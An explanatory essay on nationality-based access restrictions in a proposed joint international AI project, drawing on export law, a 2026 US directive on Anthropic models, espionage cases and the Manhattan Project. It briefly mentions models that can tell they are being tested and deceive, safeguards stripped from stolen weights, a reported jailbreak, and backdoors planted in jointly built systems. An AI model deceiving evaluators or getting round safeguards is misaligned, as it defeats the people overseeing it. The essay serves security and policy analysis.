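# Restricting access by nationality inside a joint AI project

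## What a joint AI project holds, and from whom it must be protected

A joint AI project is one organisation, owned or overseen by several member states, that trains advanced AI models with staff from those states. The host state of a data centre or laboratory is the member state where it is located. The idea comes from proposals such as *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Supporters hope that a shared effort would slow the race between countries and keep any single country from controlling the technology. Forethought also cautions that involving more actors could make information security harder.

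A joint AI project would hold secrets that many outsiders want, and it would have to decide which of its employees may see them. It could restrict access by nationality, so that an engineer from one member state could open a file that a colleague from another could not. Or it could let everyone inside see everything, as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, does with its research.

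### Weights, training code and safety findings

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that during training, the model works through very large numbers of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. Anyone with the final weights and enough computers can run the model, retrain it for other purposes and try to strip out its safeguards, without doing the original research. RAND, an American research organisation, therefore described the weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* as the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work.

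The file of model weights is in the range of terabytes, but copying it would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Nobody could memorize it, because one terabyte holds 500 billion numbers at two bytes each, and a few thousand of them read off a screen are useless. A person can also type questions to a model and read its answers all day without ever having the file. The danger for weights is therefore in the copying, which cannot be undone. Developers can no more recall a stolen copy on a foreign server than they can recall weights they have published.

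Training code means the software, data recipes and methods with which the project makes a model, including what staff know but never wrote down. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, compares the theft of much the same asset with the theft of weights. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while stolen methods give the thief nothing that runs but can be applied to one model after another. A training recipe may be worth a great deal to a state with its own AI programme, but a thief without chips, data and engineers can do little with it except sell it. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a state whose methods are sixteen months behind needs four times the computing for the same result.

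Methods range in length from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Engineers have to read training code to work on it, and the project cannot make them forget it when they leave. At best, what they know will go out of date. Some methods give an advantage for only weeks before others discover them independently or develop something better, though some may stay valuable for years.

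Safety findings are results about how a model can fail or deceive, how people can misuse it, and how developers can make it safer. An example would be a test that still works when the model can tell it is being tested. Many of these findings are no less useful when shared. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including the United States and China. It describes research on managing AI's risks as often being of mutual interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property.

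Other findings are harder to share. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon can involve information that bears on national security, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Estimating how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks may require detailed knowledge of those networks. A description of how to defeat a safeguard is as useful to an attacker as to the engineer who has to repair it. If a weakness leaks, the project can make the leak less useful by fixing the model, provided nobody already holds a copy of the old weights.

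These assets overlap. Access to the weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the kind of answers people rate highly, is both a training method and a safety technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it to illustrate what a thief gains by stealing methods, since anyone who had obtained it before publication could have improved every later model they trained. Bucknall and colleagues use it as their example of safety work that also raises a model's performance. A project that wanted to restrict its training code but share its safety findings would have to decide whether to restrict or share a result like this.

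### Leak and defection

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage for the benefit of China. According to the evidence summarised in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal cloud account over about a year. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one training computer. Meanwhile he was secretly involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he was founding.

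In August the judge upheld Ding's theft conviction but acquitted him of espionage. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the evidence did not prove that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding was appealing the theft conviction. The pages he took are the same under either verdict, but the judge and jury disagreed about whether the evidence tied a government to the theft.

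A joint project needs to distinguish leaks from defection. A *leak* occurs when an individual passes the project's secrets to someone not entitled to them. *Defection* occurs when a member state breaks the agreement, for example by copying the model or secretly training another. The two can coincide, as when a government places an agent on the staff or pressures a citizen who already works there. What counts as a leak also depends on the project's rules. If every member state is entitled to all the training code, an engineer who describes it to her own government has not leaked it.

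A more recent case, so far only an allegation, concerns spoken secrets. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) adds that he had no authority to take part in meetings there, and that those meetings often covered unpublished research and dealings with government. Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, and that the complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. If the allegation is true, nobody can yet say whether he acted alone or for a state, and a project that found such a device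 would have to choose its response before it knew.

The resources behind the two dangers differ enormously. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort attackers into five levels of capability. They place a disloyal employee at the third level, alongside criminal groups that can put about ten professionals and up to $1 million into one operation. The fourth level covers the routine operations of leading state agencies, with about 100 specialists, a year of work and up to $10 million. The fifth covers the few top-priority operations of the most capable states, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. Non-member states would attack a joint project from outside at the fourth or fifth level. A member state could draw on similar money and would also have dozens of citizens already inside with valid passes.

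A host state might not need to steal, because the data centres are on its territory. Forethought worries that the United States, which would host half of the project's data centres under the proposal, could take full control of them once AGI exists. Background checks, access logs and the threat of prison work tolerably well against individuals, but much less well against a government, which carries out the background checks on its own citizens and can shield them from prosecution.

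### Why member states mix their staff

The project could avoid some of this trouble by hiring only citizens of the host state, while the other members paid their share and waited for results. One reason not to is that this would exclude foreign talent. Rivals have pooled expertise and money before when a technology was too expensive for any one of them, and Bucknall and colleagues cite the International Space Station and ITER, the fusion experiment, as examples. AI researchers are widely scattered. By one measure, based on where researchers took their first degree, nearly half of the top tier come from China, and AI Frontiers warns that an American project might be unable to complete background checks on a large fraction of the people it wanted.

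Members also want a share of what the project makes. They can get part of it by using the finished model over a network, which requires no access to secrets. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for a partnership of allies led by the United States, recognises that participating states may want the weights themselves, even though the partnership would have to withstand espionage by states. Engineers who go home after some years on the project also bring their state know-how, whether or not the agreement mentions it.

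The remaining reason is mutual monitoring. Because staff from different states work side by side, those from one state may notice and report a breach by another. Bucknall and colleagues make a related point about shared infrastructure, which makes it easier for each party to detect a rival's progress on it. Limits on access could do the most damage to mutual monitoring, since an engineer who may not read a colleague's work is badly placed to notice anything wrong with it. Pooling talent requires less access, because people need to read only what their own jobs call for.

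### Allies and rivals

Allies start a joint project with some trust and some existing ways of working together. Forethought would build its founding group partly from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, because these countries already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The main threat of theft would then come from outside the group. But friendly states may still fear what the strongest of them would do with a decisive technology. To guard against defection by the United States, the proposal gives the leaders of every founding member a switch that can shut down the data centres.

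When the members include rivals, each has to ask whether cooperation helps the other side more than its own. Bucknall and colleagues list ways this can happen even in safety research: the rival may gain more capability from the work, learn something about another sensitive technology, or plant a backdoor (a hidden way in) in a jointly built system. Rivals therefore have stronger reasons than allies do to keep each other away from the training code and to watch each other. An access rule that suits allies may fail between rivals, and vice versa.

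### An example with three states

Suppose states A, B and C run a project with 300 technical staff, of whom 120 come from A, 90 from B and 90 from C. They work in twelve teams of 25. Each team has about ten people from A and seven or eight each from B and C. Half of the project's computers are in A. These numbers stay the same whether the three states are allies or rivals.

The project could apply *need-to-know*, the rule that people see a secret only if their own task requires it, whatever their rank or clearance (a government's approval to handle secrets). Applying this rule to the weights may not disrupt much work. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories does not require direct read access to the full weights of the leading model.

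A *compartment* is a body of information open only to a named group of people. In a *national compartment*, the project chooses the group by nationality. For example, state A might reserve the training code for its own 120 people and shut out the other 180. In a *mixed compartment*, the project chooses a small group by task from several states, such as two people each from A, B and C who look after the stored weights.

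Smaller compartments reduce the risk of a leak, and a Rough estimate gives the scale. If each reader independently leaks with probability *p* in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among *n* readers is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in a thousand. The annual chance is then about 26% if all 300 people can read everything, 11% for a national compartment of 120, 2.5% for one mixed team of 25 and 0.6% for the mixed compartment of six. A's citizens would have to be nearly five times less likely to leak than the average member of a mixed team for the national compartment of 120 to match the team's risk. A could reduce the chance to 1% by limiting its compartment to the ten A nationals in the relevant team, but the other fifteen members could then not read the work they are there to do.

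Need-to-know by team protects the project better against a lone leaker than against a state that defects. A lone leaker can give away roughly a twelfth of the project's work. State B has seven or eight citizens in each of the twelve teams, so twelve of them, one per team, could together report on everything. Compartments by team therefore barely hinder B if it can count on its citizens. A national compartment reserved for A would hinder B, but it would do nothing to stop A from defecting. A already has half of the computers, and it would now also have work that nobody from B or C could inspect. The project still has to decide which of its 300 people may read the weights, the training code and the safety findings.

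## Nationality as a test for who may have access

The simplest way to divide the 300 staff would be by passport. A personnel office could do this in an afternoon without judging anyone's character. Governments already use such rules, such as the American marking NOFORN, which closes a document to all foreigners. But the project would have to define nationality, and its choice of definition would affect which staff get access.

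### What counts as a person's nationality

An engineer born in state C moved to state A as a student, became a permanent resident and took A's citizenship at 35. C let her keep her old passport. The joint project employs her directly, so neither government pays her. She asks to read a file that is closed to nationals of C.

| Test | Her nationality | May she read the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Any present citizenship | A and C | No |
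| Most recent citizenship or permanent residence | A | Yes |
| Any citizenship ever held | A and C | No, even if she gives up C's passport |
| Country of birth | C | No, and nothing she does can change it |
| Country of residence | A | Yes |
| Employer | Neither | Yes |

Access also depends on how the restriction is worded. If the project counts every current citizenship, a citizen of both A and C may read a file "reserved for nationals of A" but not one "closed to nationals of C". The order in which people acquired their citizenships can also matter. If the project counts only the most recent one, someone born in A who later became a citizen of C by marriage counts as a national of C, while someone who acquired the same citizenships in the reverse order counts as a national of A.

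Each test rests on a guess about where pressure on an employee would come from. Citizenship brings legal duties. Birthplace is a rough sign of where relatives live, though a poor one for somebody whose whole family emigrated when she was two. An employer can promote and dismiss. The tie to an employer is easy to overlook in a joint project, where member states may lend staff instead of letting the project hire them. A citizen of B who is on loan from a research institute in C, and paid by it, may be more exposed to C's government than the engineer is, although he has never held C's passport.

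### How US export law counts nationality

American regulators have dealt with these questions for decades. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a *deemed export*, treated as an export to that person's country. An engineer in California who explains a controlled process to a foreign colleague may need the same kind of licence as a company that ships the blueprints abroad. Two sets of rules govern these releases. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial technology, including technology with military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and the technical data behind them.

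Under the EAR, the simpler of the two systems, only a person's latest status counts. *§ 734.13 Export*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that issues the licences, assigns a release of technology or source code to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. When someone's status is unclear, the bureau looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country the person is more closely tied to, according to its *Deemed exports*.

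Under the ITAR, a release of technical data counts as an export to every country where the recipient "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency", in the text that CustomsMobile reproduces. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the example of a citizen of Haiti who later becomes a citizen of Canada. That person is Canadian under the EAR, but both Canadian and Haitian under the ITAR, even after giving up Haitian citizenship.

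In 2022 the State Department proposed to count only a person's current citizenships and residencies. It had still not adopted the change in September 2025, when the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) listed it among the department's plans. Under the proposal, a Haitian-Canadian who renounced Haitian citizenship would be treated only as Canadian, while one who kept both citizenships would still be treated as a national of both countries.

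The US deemed-export rules exempt holders of a green card (US permanent residence), naturalised citizens, refugees and people with asylum, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. If A were the United States, the rules would have stopped applying to the engineer from C when she got her green card, years before she became a citizen. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) reported in the Washington Post article *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* that the Saudi engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder at OpenAI also had a green card. A deemed-export check would therefore have given OpenAI no reason to restrict him.

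A joint project could itself count as a foreign person under ITAR. *§ 120.63 Foreign person*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (the eCFR), includes international organisations in its definition. If member states set the project up as an international organisation, an American laboratory that gave it controlled weapons data would be exporting that data, even if everyone who received it were American.

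### Contacts instead of passports

The State Department has also had to loosen its own nationality test. A European manufacturer of ITAR-controlled parts might need to know its workers' nationalities to comply with US rules, even though local law forbade it to ask. Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011) describes the rule the department issued in response, citing the administrative burden and the conflict with foreign human rights laws.

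That rule is now section 126.18 of the ITAR. It lets an approved foreign company, government body or international organisation pass unclassified defence items and data to its regular employees, including those with a second or third nationality, without a separate approval for each. There are two main ways to qualify. The employees can hold a security clearance from the host government. Or the employer can screen them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries and have non-disclosure agreements in place. The eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* lists what counts as a substantive contact:

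- regular travel to a restricted country, or a residence there
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- business relationships with people from there
- a salary or other continuing payment from there
- continued demonstrated allegiance to it
- other acts that indicate a risk of diversion, meaning that the data could end up with someone not entitled to it

Under the section, nationality does not "in and of itself" prohibit access. But an employee who has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries counts as a diversion risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. The employer must keep its screening records for five years and show them to US officials on request.

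The section still uses nationality in some cases. Another paragraph offers an easier route, with no screening for contacts, to people whose nationalities are all from NATO or European Union countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. The engineer with passports from A and C could not use it unless both states were on that list. She could still qualify through a clearance, or by showing that she no longer travels to C, earns money there or does business with people there. For classified items, a further paragraph admits British and Australian citizens with a second nationality if they hold a clearance at the level of Secret or above. The United States then relies on a trusted ally's investigation of the person and disregards the second passport.

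A joint project could not copy the list of contacts unchanged. If C were a restricted country, "continuing contact with nationals of C" would apply to everyone in a team of 25 with seven or eight members from C. The project would have to count only contacts outside work, and it would need some way to learn about them.

### The directive of June 2026

The United States briefly applied a nationality test to a leading AI model in 2026. On 9 June Anthropic, an American AI company, launched two versions of its strongest model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against requests on subjects such as cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and was for a limited group of institutions.

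On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere in the world. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that this included its own foreign employees. The government believed that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen showed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

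The letter's scope depended on how it defined a foreigner. Anthropic referred to any "foreign national", while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, referred to any "foreign person", a term that excludes green-card holders in export law. A permanent resident on Anthropic's staff would have lost access only under Anthropic's wording.

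According to Mayer Brown, the letter was new in several ways. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also departed from the department's longstanding advice to companies that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The licence requirement applied to all foreigners, although one of the letter's legal grounds concerned military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia.

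Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. It also had to consider people who used the models indirectly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a customer may have built the model into internal tools, or into autonomous agents that send it requests all day. A foreign employee of an American customer could be using the model through such a tool without knowing it.

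Allies got no special treatment. The New York Post's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026) reported that British prime minister Keir Starmer had asked for an exception for British nationals and companies. A US official told the paper that exempting any country, even a close ally, would be "completely illogical". According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the European Commission warned that the controls should not discriminate, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against them. An American customer with employees in Canada sued.

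On 26 June Lutnick's second letter removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign staff (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The controls on Fable 5 remained. The department had in effect replaced a test of nationality with a test of employer, since a French engineer could now use Mythos 5 only if they worked for Anthropic or an approved organisation.

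The department withdrew all the June controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch".

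### What a joint project can learn from it

A joint project would mostly avoid the trouble Anthropic had in sorting users by nationality. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had never shown the company a passport. A project with 300 staff would have a personnel file on each of them, and could sort them all in a day once its members agreed on how to define nationality.

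Indirect access would be harder to control. Suppose an engineer from A lets an AI agent read the restricted training code and write a summary into a tool her whole team uses. Her colleagues from C can now learn what is in code they are not allowed to open. The project would need to apply the restriction to anything its agents produce from the code, as well as to the code itself.

The episode also shows that one minister in a host state could shut out every foreigner on a Friday evening. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. If the United States hosted a joint project and kept this power, its partners' staff could lose access the same way, whatever the project's own rules. Partners would presumably want the founding treaty to rule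 that out, or want enough of the work done elsewhere that it could continue despite such an order.

The June case offers almost no evidence on whether nationality is a good predictor of leaks. The government said it feared that users would get round the safeguards (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*), and the eventual settlement was also about safeguards. Anthropic's foreign staff were without the models for two weeks, which is too short to measure the work the company lost or any leaks the ban prevented. The order also came from one government to one private company, and no other state had a contractual right to the models.

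### Proposals for wider bars

The news site The Information reported that members of the administration had earlier suggested going further and barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Industry opposition kept the idea out of an executive order on AI in June. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel 2026, in Just Security) gives this account and makes the fullest argument so far for vetting AI staff individually instead.

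In June the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee urged the Energy Department to limit Chinese nationals' access to the US national laboratories. They have also introduced the GATE Act, a bill that would restrict access for nationals of adversary countries. *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026), by the news agency IANS, cites government data showing more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year. The count includes visits for ordinary research, so it does not measure espionage.

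A newer federal rule is aimed at a gap in hardware controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), published on 15 November, concerns people who use advanced American chips remotely through data centres in third countries. The rule does not settle what a foreign engineer inside an American laboratory may read.

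### Arguments for the test

The most persuasive argument for a nationality test is the risk of coercion. A government can threaten an engineer's parents, seize her flat or refuse to renew her brother's business licence, and she may give in even if she has no sympathy for that government. Good character offers limited protection against this, and a hiring interview will not reveal a threat that comes three years later. The test relies on C's citizens being more likely to have relatives or property in C that its government can reach. That is often true, but the engineer's relatives may all have moved to A, and a citizen of A may have parents-in-law in C.

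Legal duty is a separate consideration. Senators Cotton and Lee point to China's National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. An employee who receives a request from her own government may have to break either its law or the project's rules. Nationality itself matters here because the duty comes with citizenship. A joint project that includes China could ask it to waive the duty for project staff, but the other members would have few ways to check that it had.

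Another argument for the test is statistical. Intelligence services find it easier to approach people whose language they share, whose families they know and whose patriotism they can appeal to. If agents are more common among C's nationals, excluding those nationals will remove more agents per person excluded than excluding staff at random. A passport is also easy to check, while vetting takes investigators. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials who testified to the House Intelligence Committee in July doubted that US agencies were keeping up with China's efforts to steal technology.

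### False positives and lost talent

An invented example illustrates the strength of the statistical argument. Suppose each of C's 90 staff has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an agent of a foreign intelligence service, and each of the other 210 staff has a 1 in 5,000 chance. The expected number of agents is 90/1,000 = 0.09 among C's staff and 210/5,000 = 0.042 among the rest, or 0.132 in all. Excluding everyone from C removes 30% of the staff and about 68% of the expected agents, and lowers the chance that the project has at least one agent from about 12% to 4%.

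That is a real gain, but 999 of every 1,000 people excluded would be innocent. With only 90 people to exclude, there is a 91% chance that none of them is an agent and that the project loses nearly a third of its people for no security benefit. If 1 in 100 of C's staff were an agent, the chance of at least one among the 90 would be about 60%, and a project guarding something as valuable as the weights might well think the exclusion worthwhile. Nobody knows the true rates, so advocates of a ban and advocates of openness both have to guess them.

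The 68% is probably also too high, because it doesn't account for C's response. If C's citizens cannot read the code, C's intelligence service has a reason to recruit someone who can. The best-known wartime atomic spies, for example, were American and British citizens who spied for the Soviet Union. The ban would still make C's work harder, since bribing a foreigner is riskier than pressuring a compatriot. But the rate among the remaining 210 would rise, and the project might relax, believing it had dealt with the problem.

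The loss of talent could be severe. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States as of July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. They also cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo, in which 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. (The figure of nearly half in the previous section covers only the top tier.) Both figures go by birth or education, so they include many people who are now American citizens and whom a rule based on present citizenship would not exclude. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that a general ban on foreigners could make it illegal to develop frontier models, because so many of the people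 who build them are foreign.

Engineers who are turned away can use their skills elsewhere. Khawam and Schnabel note that China actively recruits AI researchers, including some with no previous ties to the country. In a joint project the effect would be more direct, because State C could bring its 90 people home and use them in a programme of its own, which is what the other members hoped to prevent by inviting C to join.

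Citizenship can also change when nothing else about a person does. Dwoskin and colleagues report that a member of OpenAI's national security team called in April for a faster path to citizenship for foreign AI workers. There are good reasons to want this, but becoming a citizen would not change where someone's relatives live or how much money they owe. A project that tested only for citizenship would start trusting an engineer as soon as she naturalized.

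### Vetting by conduct and contacts

Companies that handle export-controlled technology usually manage foreign staff through a *technology control plan*, a written set of procedures for who may see the controlled material and under what conditions. It covers management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Khawam and Schnabel want AI laboratories to adopt such plans, but with logs of what people ask their internal models and what the models output. Other industries log who opened which stored file, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

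In their scheme, the depth of vetting depends on the harm a person could do. Most employees need only a check of their immigration status and a search of official lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, also get a review of their substantive contacts. The few who could move the raw weights or disable safeguards face the most demanding scrutiny. For these roles, laboratories could borrow from SEAD-4, the guidelines US officials use to decide on security clearances. Under these guidelines, officials weigh factors such as foreign influence, preference for another country and financial trouble. Checks would continue after hiring.

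In the 300-person project, this might mean light checks on most of the staff, a review of contacts for one or two teams, and a full investigation of the six people who look after the stored weights. The engineer from C could qualify for any of these roles, while a citizen of A with gambling debts might not.

How well the vetting would work compared with a ban depends on how many agents it would catch. Assume, again for illustration, that it catches 60% of agents and wrongly rejects 5% of innocent people.

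| Rule | Staff excluded | Expected agents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude all of C's staff | 90 | 68% |
| Vet C's staff only | 4 or 5 | 41% |
| Vet all 300 | 15 | 60% |

On these numbers, vetting everyone removes almost as many agents as the ban and excludes a sixth as many people. Using nationality only as a reason to look more closely excludes even fewer, but it misses every agent from A or B. The result depends on vetting catching 60% of agents, which may be optimistic because professional agents have help hiding contacts and money. If vetting caught fewer than about 11%, it would remove fewer agents per person excluded than the ban does.

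In the OpenAI case, the engineer had worked part-time for a venture capital fund that invests in Middle Eastern technology, according to Dwoskin and colleagues. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reported that, according to prosecutors, he had also been in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family. Someone reviewing his contacts could at least have asked about ties like these, whereas a check of his immigration status would have shown only that he had a green card. But prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, and plenty of honest immigrants invest in the region they come from and know influential people there. A reviewer who rejected all of them would in effect be applying a nationality test.

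Vetting also needs capable staff. After a watchdog criticised understaffing, the Pentagon turned to AI to examine the Chinese ties of professors it funds. Sternstein (2026) reports in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* that experts warned the software's confusion about research partnerships could hide real espionage unless people made the final judgement. AI companies are also hiring counterintelligence specialists. Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that Anthropic hired 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024.

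Privacy law can also hinder vetting. In California, where most leading American laboratories are headquartered, an employer who buys an investigative report on a job candidate must disclose what it covers and let the candidate ask for a copy. That is reasonable for an ordinary job, but it could show a spy what the investigators know. Khawam and Schnabel see a partial answer in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued about a week before the letter to Anthropic. It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies, and it lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one kind of help. The government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation.

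In a joint project, someone would have to decide which government gives that recommendation. State C knows the most about its own citizens, but it also has the most reason to vouch for an agent it has placed among them. State A has reason to find fault with C's best engineers. A panel from all three states would be fairer, but each state would have to share some of its intelligence with the others and might prefer to say nothing.

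Under present US law, individual vetting would not entirely remove nationality from the decision. Khawam and Schnabel accept that some roles would still need a deemed-export licence. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work while it is pending. There are exceptions for nationals of partner countries but no comparable one for Chinese nationals, and the policy under the ITAR is to refuse them licences. These rules would therefore probably keep Chinese staff out of work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, but leave them general access to the model. If the United States and China both joined a project, the US government would have to change its policy of refusing licences before Chinese staff could take part in such tests in the United States.

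## How the Manhattan Project divided knowledge

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, brought American, British and Canadian scientists into one secret programme. It divided knowledge mainly by task and added a second, looser division by nationality. Historians now know who its most damaging spies were and roughly what each could see, so they can work out which spies either division might have stopped.

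General Leslie Groves of the US Army took charge of the project in September 1942. Factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb, from the much more common uranium-238. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, turned uranium into plutonium, the other possible bomb material. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs, while the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago worked on reactors and the chemistry of plutonium. Most of the money and people came from the United States.

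### What each worker knew

*Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history by the National Counterintelligence Center, describes how strictly Groves applied the need-to-know rule across the project. Staff worked in small teams and could not inspect or discuss other teams' work. The Army split up the blueprints for the plants so that no single reader would learn much about the whole. Equipment makers had to manufacture an item in one place and assemble it in another. Plant managers spread their orders for raw materials among several suppliers to hide what the materials were for.

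Most workers knew only about their own site, and most did not know exactly what their own building produced. At one of the Oak Ridge plants, officials gave employees a plausible but false account of the process and its product. Security officers could not explain why secrecy was so important, so they appealed to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front.

Groves applied the rule even to generals, officials and members of Congress, which he could do while the money came out of existing Army budgets. In early 1944 the project expected to need at least $600 million for the next financial year. The War Department then briefed three House leaders and, some months later, four senators. They told almost none of their colleagues.

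The Nuclear Museum describes Groves as the only person who knew about the entire project, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission. His superiors did not press him for details. In Manhattan Project Voices' *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, he recalled keeping a serious technical problem at Oak Ridge from one of them, and added that nobody in that man's position should have given him so much freedom. A joint AI project could hardly copy this arrangement, because if one director from the host state were the only person who saw everything, the other member states could not check what he told them.

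Groves enforced the rule with his own security service. It had eleven branch offices around the country, undercover agents in laboratories and plants, and surveillance squads who posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers. Leading scientists had bodyguards who also worked as their drivers. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that security staff opened more than 1,500 leak investigations. Most of the leaks they traced came from carelessness or ignorance, and the National Counterintelligence Center counts only about a hundred instances of espionage.

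### The British and the Quebec Agreement

In December 1942 James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's civilian leaders, argued in a letter for cutting the British out of most of the work. Wellerstein (2012) summarises the letter in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*. Conant thought the only good reason to share military secrets with an ally was to help win the current war. Britain was not producing any bomb material, so he reasoned that knowing how to produce it would not help the British fight Germany. He therefore wanted them to receive information only on the parts they were working on, which excluded bomb design, reactors and plutonium. He thought this would also make secrecy easier to control. He accepted that Canada might respond by withholding uranium ore and heavy water, a material used in some reactors.

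The article *The British Mission* reports that by then the only real exchange left between the Americans and the British concerned heavy water and gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium. British officials who visited in late 1942 also found that the Americans were using need-to-know as an excuse to withhold information. An engineer in a joint AI project could suspect the same. If a manager from state A tells her that her job does not require a file, she cannot tell whether the real reason is her job or her nationality. A rule that divides knowledge by task will reassure the other members only if they have some say in who decides what a task requires.

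Winston Churchill eventually persuaded President Roosevelt to let the British back in. The *Quebec Agreement* of August 1943 had a different rule for each of three kinds of exchange:

- The members of a joint policy committee, and their immediate technical advisers, would exchange information on every part of the project.
- In research and development, exchange would be "full and effective" between people in the two countries who worked on the same part of the field.
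- For the design, construction and operation of large plants, the two sides would make ad hoc arrangements, wherever these seemed necessary or desirable to finish the project as early as possible.

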